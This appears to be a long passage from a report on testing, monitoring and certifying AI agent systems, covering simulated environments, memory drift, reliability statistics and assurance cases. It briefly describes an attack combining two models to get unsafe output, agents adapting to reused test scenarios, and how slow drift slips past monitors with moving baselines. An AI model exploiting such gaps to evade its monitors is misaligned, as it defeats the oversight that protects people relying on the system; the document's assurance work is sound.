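The number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of agents. Five agents that each come in four versions can form 1,024 groups, and testing each group 300 times would take 307,200 runs. Ten such agents can form more than a million groups. The number of possible communication patterns also grows quickly. Eight agents have 28 possible pairings, so there are about 268 million ways to choose which pairs communicate.

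Engineers reduce such numbers with combinatorial testing, which covers every small combination of choices instead of every complete set. For the five agents, 16 well-chosen groups include every pairing of versions, and running each group 300 times would take only 4,800 runs. But testing pairs works only if failures depend on at most two choices, and Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated that premise for agents. The premise fails easily when agents share resources. If three plans each need four trucks and the unit has ten, any two plans are feasible together but all three are not.

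The group also needs adversarial tests of its own. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. Single-agent tests are still an easy way to reject bad agents, but passing them is weak evidence about the group.

Designers can make whole-group testing more manageable by allowing fewer couplings. They can fix the membership and the connections, and have agents exchange dates, positions and numbers of trucks in defined fields that ordinary code compares. Such code would catch the fuel that arrives after the unit has left and the plans that need twelve trucks, but not a misunderstanding in the agents' remaining free text.

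For the remaining text, testers can plant errors and track how far they spread. They might change one figure in the supply helper's message in 200 runs and count how often the wrong figure reaches the final plan. If it does in 30 runs, about 15 per cent of such errors get through. The 14 failure types identified by Cemri and colleagues offer a starting list of errors to plant. Testers would need to repeat this test at each handover, since an agent that catches a wrong number of trucks may still accept a wrong date.

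## Validating a simulated environment that contains other agents

A test that plants wrong figures in a group's messages to see how far errors spread also needs a simulated world for the group to act in. For the military planning assistant, that world contains roads, weather and fuel, which engineers can model with physics and check against measurements. It also contains an enemy, truck drivers and staff officers, who have to be simulated by software. The environment link between test and use depends on how closely that software behaves like the real people.

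### The Sandia workshop of 2016

In June 2016 Sandia held a workshop for specialists in checking physics models and specialists in modelling complex systems, such as electric grids and computer networks under attack. The participants asked whether the methods used for weapon components could be extended to such systems or entirely new methods were needed.

A white paper by Tsao and colleagues in the workshop record lists the obstacles to validation. Complex systems often lack both established theory and data, and the event of interest may never have happened. Small differences can push a system over a threshold. A model can also change the system it describes, because people act on its output. The hardest systems contain parts that pursue goals and adapt by trial and selection. One workshop participant, Curtis Johnson, gave the example of spammers, who keep changing their methods, so the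 data that helps catch them today may be useless tomorrow. Johnson added that a purely physical model of a power grid leaves out the owners of the power lines, who might have reasons to welcome a blackout.

The participants' ideas fell into four research areas:

- The value of information: how much a piece of data improves the model or the decision.
- Strong tests: whether the demanding comparisons used for physics models can work for complex systems, or at least for parts of them.
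- Risk: how uncertainty in a model turns into risk for the person who relies on it.
- Model design: how to build a model from the start so that others can assess its credibility.

The discussion of strong tests came closest to the problem of simulated people. Its participants wanted to break a complex model into simpler pieces and test each one, but the next question in the notes is "how do you validate their interaction?" They also suggested measuring something related when the quantity of interest can't be measured directly, such as using sales of cold medicine to estimate flu infections. Another idea was to combine the outputs of several models and define the result as valid. This is less promising because models that share a wrong assumption would agree with one another, as would the AI judges that share a fault.

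The white paper also points out an advantage of adaptive systems, which is that a modeller who knows the goals of their parts can leave out much of the detail. An enemy that wants to stop convoys will probably go where the convoys are, whatever its chain of command looks like. However, the workshop produced a research agenda but no tested method.

### How modellers check simulated people

Social scientists have long simulated people with *agent-based models*, in which many simulated individuals each follow a set of rules. ("Agent" has an older meaning here, and most of these individuals contain no AI.)

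The simplest check is to ask experts whether the model looks plausible. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), a review of agent-based models for policy-making, describes a stricter version that Schruben proposed in 1980. Experts receive a shuffled mix of reports from the real system and the simulation and try to tell them apart. This test needs many reports. With 20 reports, half of them real, an expert must classify at least 15 correctly before we can rule out guessing at the usual 5 per cent significance level. An expert who classifies 70 per cent of reports correctly on average would fall short of 15 in about 58 per cent of such tests. Experts may also share the modeller's mistaken beliefs about how people behave.

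Modellers therefore compare the output with data as well, preferably with several observed patterns at once. Suppose 100 trucks refuel each day at two depots, a northern one with six pumps and a southern one with four, and records show that 60 trucks a day go north. At least three rules would explain this:

| Drivers' rule | Average going north | Typical daily variation | Drivers who use the same depot two days running | Average going north after the northern depot loses two pumps |
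|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random, with a 60% chance of north | 60 | About 5 trucks | 52% | 60 |
| Always use the same depot, which is the northern one for 60 drivers | 60 | None | 100% | 60 |
| Join whichever depot has the shorter wait | 60 | Almost none | About 52% | 50 |

(The last rule assumes that drivers can see both queues and arrive in a different order each day.)

All three rules reproduce the average, so it can't distinguish between them. If the daily variation is close to zero, it rules out random choice, and the share of repeat visits then separates habit from queue-watching. A modeller who checked only the average could correctly report a perfect match and still be wrong about what happens when pumps break down.

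Modellers call this problem, in which different processes lead to the same outcome, *equifinality*. It affects a model's parameter values as well as its rules. *Addressing equifinality in agent-based modeling* (2024) describes how hard it is to calibrate a model when several sets of parameter values fit the observations equally well. In the depot example, suppose some drivers watch the queues and the rest stick to their habits. The watchers even out the waits, so 60 trucks go north whether 1 per cent of drivers are watching or all of them are, and you can't tell from the average how many are.

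*Sensitivity analysis*, which varies an assumption and records how much the result changes, shows when this matters. If the northern depot loses two pumps and no drivers watch the queues, 60 trucks still go north. If 10 per cent of drivers watch, the number falls to 54. At about 17 per cent it reaches 50, and a larger share makes no difference. The modeller therefore only needs to know whether the share is above or below 17 per cent, which a short survey of drivers could probably establish.

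Another check is to fit the model to part of the data and predict the rest. *[In]Credible Models* credits Duong with proposing this for social simulations in 2010, to catch models that fit their own data too closely. Holding back an ordinary month would achieve little, because all three depot rules would correctly predict its average. A week when two pumps were under repair would be a much better test.

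*Methods that support the validation of agent-based models* (Collins, Koehler and Lynch, 2024) reviews further options, including role-playing and inverse generative social science, which uses a computer to search for sets of rules that reproduce a known pattern. If the search finds twenty sets, the modeller has twenty possible explanations to narrow down.

### When governments rely on the model

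Trusting an agent-based model too much can do serious damage. *[In]Credible Models* gives the example of a fishery model that overestimated how fast cod reproduce, which led to overfishing and the near-collapse of the North Atlantic stock. The risk of relying on a bad model is called the *model user's risk*, and the risk of people rejecting a good one is called the *model builder's risk*.

The review recommends that modellers keep a running plan of every test and its outcome, and that independent assessors decide whether the model is good enough for the proposed use. The US Coast Guard already has such a process, in which the organisation sets the acceptance criteria before the assessment. Formal assessment like this is rare outside the military. An earlier survey cited in the review, covering agent-based models used in policy since 2000, found no mention of any public administration formally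 assessing a model's quality before using it.

A less ambitious use of a simulation is to rank policies without predicting their exact effects. The ranking can still be wrong if real people respond to the policies differently from the simulated ones, even though every policy is tested on the same simulated people. Suppose 100 drivers use two depots, and 60 of them usually go to the northern one, which has lost two pumps. Planners can either repair one of those pumps or add two at the southern depot. A model that assumes fixed habits would rank the repair first, because the 60 drivers would keep going north and gain nothing from the southern pumps. If real drivers watch the queues and switch depots, adding the two southern pumps would shorten the average wait more.

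### Populations made of language models

Testers can use language models instead of hand-written rules to simulate the other agents. A tester can ask a model to play a tired staff officer or an impatient driver, and it will produce fluent and varied behaviour. Realism is mostly a concern for simulated people, because if the other parties in deployment will be AI agents, the tester can often run the actual software in the test.

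*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version revised in September 2026, audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six principles, whose initials form the name:

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | The simulated people differ from one another | 85% |
| Interaction | They respond to one another, not to statistics supplied by the researcher | 93% |
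| Memory | They retain and update what they have learned | 84% |
| Minimal control | The instructions do not dictate the behaviour under study | 47% |
| Unawareness | Most models can't work out the purpose of the experiment | 38% |
| Realism | Researchers use data about real people as the reference, not just a theory | 36% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six. The percentages leave out studies that didn't report enough to judge, so the true rates may be lower.

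In the unawareness test, six recent models read each study's instructions and identified its purpose in 65 per cent of cases. As with evaluation awareness, this doesn't show that recognition changes their behaviour. The figures for minimal control are also uncertain, because AI models made those judgements and agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The models tended to flag personality descriptions that the human experts considered necessary.

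The audit also includes new versions of five published experiments. In one, simulated people spread fake news and were originally instructed to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. Removing that instruction cut the share who believed the news from 56 to 33 per cent. Another experiment tested the theory that friendships settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Of the groups the models formed, 61 per cent fitted the theory when the models received a list of who liked whom, but only 34 per cent did when they had to infer this from conversation.

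One of the five results held up. A few members of a simulated social network still gathered far more friends than the rest, even after the researchers stopped telling the models how popular everyone was. The researchers had picked experiments that already broke at least one principle, so the five results don't show how often published findings would fail. They mostly show that the outcome depends on the set-up, and they don't establish which set-up is closer to real people.

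Direct comparisons between simulated and real people have mixed results. According to *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026), large replication studies found that simulated and real participants respond similarly, on average, to experimental treatments. But simulated individuals can drift from their assigned characters over a conversation. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) finds good agreement in the literature for clearly specified decisions, but much more doubt about complicated ones. A war game would involve complicated decisions, so that doubt would apply to it.

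Many of the comparisons concern averages. One study listed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) checked whether simulated auctions reproduced the average effects seen in the laboratory, and whether those effects had the right sign. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites work in which simulated samples failed to match the full variation among real people. More detailed personas may not help, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that they fail to reproduce individuals faithfully.

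A simulated environment can be much too safe if its agents differ from each other less than real people do. Suppose half of all real staff officers catch every bad option and the other half catch none, while every simulated officer has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching each one. The average catch rate is 50 per cent in both cases. If the planning assistant gives one officer five bad options, all five get through half the time with real officers, but only about 3 per cent of the time with simulated ones. A test team that had validated only the average would underestimate the chance of all five getting through by a factor of 16.

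### An explicit validation table

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in AI models and, unlike most studies, sets out its evidence clearly enough for a reader to see what it supports. The market has six AI developers, a regulator, funders, news media, 51 groups of customers and an organisation that publishes benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. In the main runs, language models make decisions for the developers, regulator and funders. The customers follow fixed rules.

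Dave and colleagues simulated the effect of keeping benchmark questions secret. The secret questions also rewarded a somewhat different mix of skills from the public ones. Secrecy narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction on ten of thirteen benchmarks but widened it on the other three.

Their validation table separates evidence about the simulator from evidence about this particular finding. For the simulator, they rate each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored to related evidence, or simply stipulated. For the finding, they report several checks:

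| Check | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the language models with fixed rules | Same direction on 12 of 13 benchmarks | Both versions use the same scoring formulas |
| Repeat with two other language models | The finding held | Only three runs for each model |
| Keep questions secret but reward the same skills | Each gap widened in 40 to 70% of runs, roughly as chance would produce | Real secret questions may or may not reward different skills |
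| Rescore the developers' final abilities with both mixes of skills | Correct direction on all 13 benchmarks | The researchers chose the mixes |

These checks make it unlikely that the finding comes from a quirk of one language model. But they are mostly sensitivity analysis, and none compares a predicted outcome with an observed one, as the 60-metre drop did for the falling ball. Dave and colleagues acknowledge this and call the simulation a "hypothesis generator". The finding also depends on the starting conditions. When the researchers added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, two of the three gaps that had widened no longer widened in the fixed-rule runs.

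### Aircraft that avoid each other

Aviation provides the best precedent for approving software based on simulated encounters with other decision makers. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand but computed those of its successor, ACAS X, by optimisation.

The optimisation gives each outcome a cost, very high for a near collision and low for an unnecessary alert. Let s be the current situation, described by the aircraft's relative altitude, their climb rates, the time until they are close horizontally, and any advice already given. Let a be the next piece of advice, which may be none. The lowest expected cost from that situation is

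J(s) = minimum over a of [cost(s, a) + average of J(s′)]

where s′ is the situation one second later, averaged over the ways both aircraft might move. A computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest and stores the costs in a table, which the equipment on board consults every second.

For example, suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 50 for an alert. If the risk of a near collision is 0.2 per cent without advice and 0.01 per cent with a climb, the expected penalty is 20 points without an alert and 51 with one, so the system doesn't issue an alert. If the risks are 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the expected penalties are 200 and 60, so the system issues an alert to climb.

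If two aircraft both climb, they may be no safer than before, so their systems also have to coordinate. When one system chooses to climb, it sends the other aircraft a short message that rules out passing above. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a unique identifying number, reverses its choice. Unlike the planning assistant's free-text messages, these messages have so few possible contents that testers can check every combination.

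### Where the simulated encounters came from

The optimisation used a simple model of how aircraft move. To assess the result, engineers used separate *encounter models*, which generate realistic pairs of flight paths. Such models have long been used in certification. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) trace them back to one that the research organisation MITRE developed in 1984 from radar data at 12 sites. It represented only vertical motion, but it supported the US requirement for large airliners to carry TCAS. A later model, for aircraft with transponders, was built from far more data, covering nine months of records from more than 120 sensors (Kochenderfer, 2008).

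These models are mostly *Bayesian networks*, which record how the probability of each variable depends on others. The software might first draw an altitude, then a speed typical of that altitude, then a climb rate that fits both. It repeats the process for each later moment to build a flight path. Lincoln Laboratory, which developed most of the American models, used data from more than 200 radars for a model whose encounters include those with aircraft that have no transponder. The aim was to simulate flight paths that were statistically similar to the recorded ones.

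Analysts can check directly whether simulated aircraft behave like recorded ones by comparing how often each group turns, climbs or changes speed. They first have to clean the records, because a radar error can look like a sudden manoeuvre. The table of contents of a companion report by Kochenderfer lists steps for removing outliers and smoothing tracks, and a section on validating the generated flight paths.

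Analysts then run the same encounters with and without the avoidance system and compare the numbers of near collisions. A million encounters with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a near collision would produce about 100 of them, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. European analysts used far more encounters to compare ACAS X with TCAS, equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. They built their encounter model from roughly 12 million hours of radar data, so they simulated about 2,500 times as many hours as had been recorded. The rarest encounters therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how to combine events that the radars recorded separately.

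### Why it worked, and the weak spot

A few numbers describe most of what matters about two aircraft on a collision course, and radars routinely record them all day. Physics also limits how quickly an airliner can climb or turn. The avoidance logic is fixed after optimisation, so the aircraft carries the same version that was simulated. Other pilots are also trying to avoid a collision, so nobody studies the avoidance system to defeat it.

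Human behaviour is the weakest part of the simulated environment. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues find that existing validation methods account for sensor noise and differences between pilots only to a limited extent, and built an agent-based model that includes both. *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems* (2025) makes the same criticism and extends the approach to remotely piloted aircraft. Pilots' responses can decide the outcome, as they did over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, and the collision killed 71 people.

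Parts of the planning assistant's test world could meet the same standard. Drivers choosing between depots produce records every day, and queue lengths, pump numbers and past choices might explain most of their behaviour. A test team could fit a model to those records and check it against a week when pumps failed. There are no comparable records for the simulated enemy, and a real enemy would study the assistant and adapt.

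## Systems that change after they have been assessed

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X uses the same lookup table in flight that engineers tested in simulation, so the simulation results still apply to it years later. The planning assistant, by contrast, begins to differ from the tested version as soon as it stores its first note.

Evidence about an aircraft part also goes out of date, because each flight can lengthen a crack slightly, but engineers can measure how fast cracks grow. Suppose a crack in the plate from the earlier sections is 3 millimetres long and grows by at most 0.1 millimetres every 1,000 flights. It will take at least 10,000 flights to reach 4 millimetres, where the chance of failure at the working stress is 0.7 per cent. If that is the highest chance the operator accepts, the evidence lasts 10,000 flights, and then someone has to measure the crack again. Nobody knows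 a comparable rate for an agent, and a single note can change its behaviour at once.

### What version control misses

Software teams usually rely on version control, a record of every declared change to a system's files. If the record shows no change since the last test, they treat the test as current. This works for only some of the ways in which an agent can change:

| What changes | Example in the planning assistant | Does version control record it? |
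|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier retrains the coordinator's model | Yes, if the operator holds the weights; otherwise only if the supplier announces it |
| Prompts | A developer edits the instructions, or the agent rewrites its own | The developer's edit, but usually not the agent's |
| Tools | The agent gains a route finder, or an existing one starts giving different answers | The new tool, but not the change inside the old one |
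| Memory | The coordinator notes that a port is slow | No |
| Partners | Another unit updates its supply agent | Only if the same operator runs both |

Richard and colleagues use their ship-tracking system to show how memory causes problems. When one watch officer relieves another, the system hands over its inferences mixed with its observations. A guess that a certain ship is a trawler could then look like a fact to the next officer. The software hasn't changed, so current practice doesn't require a new test.

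Memory can also degrade without anyone adding anything false. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising gradually distorts what an agent has stored. For instance, "use the north road when it is dry" might become "use the north road". An agent can also learn a clumsy workaround and keep using it after a better method becomes available.

### Measurements of drift

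Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) made the clearest measurements, in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave agents memories of a user's personality, such as thrift, impatience or a taste for risk, and then set tasks where those preferences should not have mattered. A planning assistant might make a similar mistake by shortening a safety inspection because it remembered that an officer hates waiting.

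The experiment covered 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, with eight models. Depending on the model, agents chose worse settings for their tools 38 to 83 per cent of the time with the biased memories and 5 to 12 per cent of the time with neutral ones. The effect persisted under three widely used memory frameworks, and neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully removed it. Dabas and colleagues repeatedly refined the scenarios as a stress test, so these percentages don't estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. They show, however, that an agent's behaviour can get much worse while its weights and tools stay the same.

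Undoing a declared change may not undo its effects. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment on an agent with an editable description of itself and a growing memory. In one run, restoring the original description left the agent's behaviour nearly as far from its starting point as before. This may be because the 50 items it had stored in the meantime were still in memory, although it could also be a quirk of the measurement. Clearing the memory as well would remove the drift, because the model would then receive exactly the same input as at the start, but it would also remove everything useful the agent had learned.

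*Agent Drift* (2026) reports that drift reduces task success by 42 per cent and requires 3.2 times as much human intervention, but both figures are projections from a simulation, not measurements.

### What a run of successes proves

Before asking how much evidence survives a change, we need to know how much there was. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

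(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 runs needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. That failure rate isn't an extreme requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that British nuclear guidelines of the time treated 1 in 10,000 per demand as the lowest failure probability that anyone could assume for safety-critical software. Civil aircraft needed less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

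Testers rarely have 30,000 different scenarios, so they might run 300 scenarios 100 times each. Runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they need the same discount as the nine AI judges whose errors overlapped. If N is the total number of runs, m the number per scenario and ρ the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the runs are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, this is 30,000/10.9, or about 2,750, which supports a claim of only about 1 in 900.

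To see where the lost runs went, suppose a few scenarios contain a trap in which the agents fail 10 per cent of the time, and they never fail elsewhere. This produces a correlation of about 0.1. A hundred runs will almost certainly expose a trap, so 300 clean scenarios show that fewer than about 1 per cent of scenarios contain one. The failure rate is then below 10 per cent of 1 per cent, or 1 in 1,000. More runs of the same scenarios barely improve on this:

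| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs | Failure rate supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 15,800 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 300 | 100 | 2,750 | 1 in 900 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 2,970 | 1 in 1,000 |

The formula is only a rule of thumb for clean runs. If failure rates vary smoothly between scenarios instead of concentrating in a few traps, the same correlation can support a claim of about 1 in 2,300. A harder problem is that clean runs contain no information about the correlation, since there are no failures to compare. Testers have to assume a value or take one from earlier failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses statistical methods for including doubts about the tests' independence in the final claim.

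An agent that keeps its memory between runs adds another kind of correlation, because one bad note can affect every later run. Testers can remove this correlation by resetting the memory before each run, but then they are testing an agent that never accumulates experience, unlike the one people will use.

### How much evidence survives a change

The strictest answer is none. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the way to trust a fix is to run the program for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. For an observer with no other information, they put the chance of surviving a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, at

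t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. If every change resets the count of failure-free hours, an agent that stores a note every hour never accumulates more than an hour of evidence.

That is too pessimistic when there are good reasons to think the new version is no worse than the old. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study the replacement of old software with a supposedly improved version, and calculate how much such reasons should increase confidence in the new version. They use *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only a few beliefs and takes the worst result across all probability distributions consistent with them.

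In one of their examples, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The two doubts add up to 11 per cent. Before any tests, the worst case is that the new system always fails if either belief is wrong, which gives an expected failure rate of about 11 per cent. Tests quickly rule out such an obviously broken system:

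| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

The old evidence helps a lot at first. Without it, an assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would still expect a rate of about 8 per cent after ten clean tests. But the figure based on the old evidence never falls below 0.1 per cent, the bound on the old system, however many tests the new system passes. To reach a lower figure, the assessor needs further beliefs, such as some confidence that the old system has no faults.

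Littlewood and colleagues prove that skipping this calculation and treating an improved system as if it were the old one can be too optimistic, even though it may seem cautious. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the old system never fails and a 10 per cent chance that it fails half the time. If the new system is the same, ten tests without a failure almost rule out the bad case, and the expected failure rate drops to about 0.005 per cent. But if the upgrade means that the system fails only 10 per cent of the time in the bad case, the same ten tests are much weaker evidence against that case, because the system is more likely to pass them all. The expected failure rate is then about 0.4 per cent, roughly 70 times higher.

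The method is harder to apply to an agent's memory. An engineer who has reviewed a small bug fix can reasonably be 90 per cent sure that it did no harm, but nobody reviews most of the notes an agent stores. Even if each week's notes have only an independent 1 per cent chance of making the agent worse, the chance that none has done so after a year is about 59 per cent.

### Freezing the system and retesting it

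Freezing the system is the simplest way to keep test results valid. The operator fixes the weights, prompts and tools, refuses updates from suppliers, and restores the tested memory before each task. This prevents every change in the first table except those inside tools or partners that someone else runs. But it also removes much of the reason for using an agent. Richard and colleagues note that freezing the memory of the ship-tracking system would defeat its purpose, because each officer needs the picture that the previous one built up. Fixing the weights but leaving the memory live would preserve that picture, but the system could still change through its memory, the route that Dabas and colleagues measured.

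The alternative is to let the system change and retest it after a specified trigger. The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug development calls this *life-cycle maintenance*. It notes that some models are "self-evolving" and asks sponsors to expect changes that the model makes on its own. Sponsors should plan which performance measures to monitor, how often, and what result will trigger a retest. After a change, they may have to repeat parts of the original assessment, and they must follow the regulations on reporting changes that affect performance.

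For the system that checks how full vials are, the trigger might be a rise in disagreements with hand measurements. That would catch a gradual loss of accuracy even if nobody knew its cause. This method relies on the factory's continuing supply of correct answers for comparison, which the planning assistant doesn't have.

Retesting can also take more runs than the original test. If the assistant needs 30,000 clean runs each time and its trigger fires every week, the testers need over 1.5 million runs a year. Triggers based on group membership are easier to define. Richard and colleagues cite a proposed rule that any change to the set of agents in a group should reopen the assessment of the whole group, even if each new agent has passed its own tests.

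### Approving changes in advance

The manufacturer of an approved medical device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA for each significant change. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency approve a set of future changes together with the original device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without further submissions.

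For example, a company might plan to retrain a program that finds tumours whenever a hospital buys a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95 per cent of the tumours in a fixed set of scans before the hospital uses it on patients' scans. The plan would not cover extending the program to a different disease.

The plan can be quite flexible. According to Healthcare Dive's report on an earlier version of the guidance, manufacturers should state whether they will introduce changes automatically or by hand, and whether every device will get the same change or some will adapt to a particular hospital or patient. But each change must be specific enough to verify and validate. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

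Under the drug guidance, a sponsor and the agency can similarly agree beforehand which changes to a model need no submission. In both cases, the manufacturer has to work out much of the plan for changes before it knows what it will learn from use.

A badly written plan can also let performance decline. Suppose the tumour plan allowed each version's detection rate to be one percentage point lower than the previous version's. After ten updates, the rate could be ten points lower even though every update met the rule. Comparing each version with the originally approved one avoids this.

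### Watching for drift

Monitoring can catch changes that nobody planned or declared. The most direct method is to count failures, but this is slow when failures are rare. If the true failure rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the operator needs about 90,000 runs, with every failure correctly identified, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change and at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

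Monitors therefore track more frequent events, such as which tools the agent calls and in what order. Testers run the agent repeatedly from the same starting memory to learn how much its behaviour varies by chance, then look for larger changes once it is in use. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes another kind of detector that needs no access to the model's weights. The detector measures how closely the agent's behaviour resembles examples of good and bad conduct and combines the similarities into one score. Such a detector depends heavily on its examples, and texts that look similar can still lead to different actions.

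A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss slow drift. For example, an alarm that triggers when errors rise by 20 per cent in a week will not trigger if they rise by 5 per cent every week, even though the error rate will be more than 12 times as high after a year. Richard and colleagues recommend also keeping a fixed reference.

One form of fixed reference is a *frozen twin*, a copy of the agent with the memory it had when it was approved. The operator gives the deployed agent and the twin a sample of the same live requests and compares their answers. If the deployed agent avoids a bridge and the twin doesn't, the deployed agent may have learned that the bridge is closed, or it may have picked up a false rumour. Someone has to find out which, so the twin saves less work than it seems to. Investigators can remove one memory item at a time and repeat the request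 to find the one responsible. This is easier if the agent recorded where each item came from, which Richard and colleagues say deployed systems rarely do.

Deleting the bad item may not remove the error, because the agent may already have copied it into summaries or passed it to its partners. Restoring an older snapshot of the memory removes the copies too, but it also erases everything else the agent has learned since the snapshot was taken.

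### Approvals that expire

Letting approval expire protects against changes that no monitor has caught. Richard and colleagues propose that approval should lapse under defined conditions and that a named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Approval could expire on a set date, after a set number of runs, or after the system has added a set amount of new memory. For the planning assistant, a limit on new memory makes more sense than a date, because the assistant may change more in a busy week than in a quiet month.

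Engineers could set a time limit for the cracked plate because they knew how fast the crack could grow. With an agent, the assessor has to estimate how often harmful changes occur. If the chance of one is 1 per cent a week, an approval that lasts ten weeks leaves about a 10 per cent chance of an undetected harmful change by the end. If the weekly chance is actually 5 per cent, that rises to 40 per cent. Shorter approvals reduce this risk but increase the testing bill. If an approval lapses in the middle of a campaign, staff also lose a system they may no longer know how to work without.

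### Whether a process can be approved instead

All these measures shift approval from a fixed system towards the process by which it changes. Some engineers think this is unavoidable. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) proposes spacecraft that would change their functions after reaching a world nobody has visited. A trip to Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so engineers can't send one probe to look and then design the next. Ono and colleagues argue that ordinary requirements assume engineers can specify a system's behaviour in advance, and they want a less rigid process. Their plan is still a roadmap, and losing a probe would probably harm nobody, so the plan doesn't settle what an authority should accept where lives are at stake.

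A good record is weaker evidence of a process's reliability than it might appear. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. With no other information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the method is used to update a system, then after ten good updates the next one still has a 1 in 12 chance of being bad. It takes 98 good updates to reduce that to 1 in 100, and this assumes the next update is of the same kind as the others.

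The test that each update must pass also lets some bad updates through. A version that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If an agent proposes 100 such versions in a year, about five will enter service. Reusing the same 300 scenarios makes this worse, because the agent can adapt to them without getting better at anything else.

Even so, approving a process can work when changes arrive in batches that someone can test before use and undo afterwards. The tumour program works this way, and an agent could be designed to do the same. The planning assistant could hold new notes for testers to release once a week if the updated assistant passed. Waiting a week to learn about a closed bridge would be dangerous, so simple facts in defined fields could take effect at once, while preferences and general lessons waited. The results of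 Dabas and colleagues suggest that it is sensible to hold back preferences.

The authority would then know that each version had passed a stated test before entering service. It could claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 only if each batch completed about 30,000 independent runs without a failure, or if there were good evidence that the earlier results still applied. If the assistant has to act on a new lesson within the same run, or its partners change without notice, the test can't be held before the change takes effect. The authority can then still approve limits that ordinary software enforces, such as the ten trucks per run, but it can't rely on the process to keep the agents' behaviour close to what it assessed.

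## Which claims can be certified, and the dispute over engineering methods

An authority that approves a limit of ten trucks per run needs a reason to believe the limit will hold. Engineers set out this reason in an assurance case, which has three parts. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "no run moves more than ten trucks". Evidence is what people have observed, such as the software blocking 500 attempts to move an eleventh truck. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that every movement order has to pass through the same piece of code. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced assurance cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

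An assurance case can fail even when its claim is clear and its evidence is sound. Suppose the planning assistant gains a tool for hiring civilian trucks, and hire orders bypass the code. The 500 blocked attempts would no longer show that the limit holds. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls for theories that lead "from something measured to something useful". It also says that people who write assurance cases should record every doubt about the argument, called a *defeater*, and keep it in the case until someone refutes it or the authority accepts the risk. "Trucks might move by another route" would be a defeater for the ten-truck limit. Recording such doubts helps counter the tendency to collect only favourable evidence.

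### Eight assumptions about the system under test

Richard and colleagues looked for the assumptions that such arguments rely on. They counted a testing practice only if a document specified what it examines, at which stage and against what criterion. For each of the 240 practices they found, they recorded what it takes for granted about the system, keeping only assumptions that the description stated or directly implied. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. The result was eight assumptions in four groups, all of which agents weaken:

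| Group | Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Similar requests can lead to very different trajectories |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its sources during the run |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and services is known before deployment | New tools and agents can join later |
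| Stability | Repeated runs are independent draws from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, and memory can link runs |
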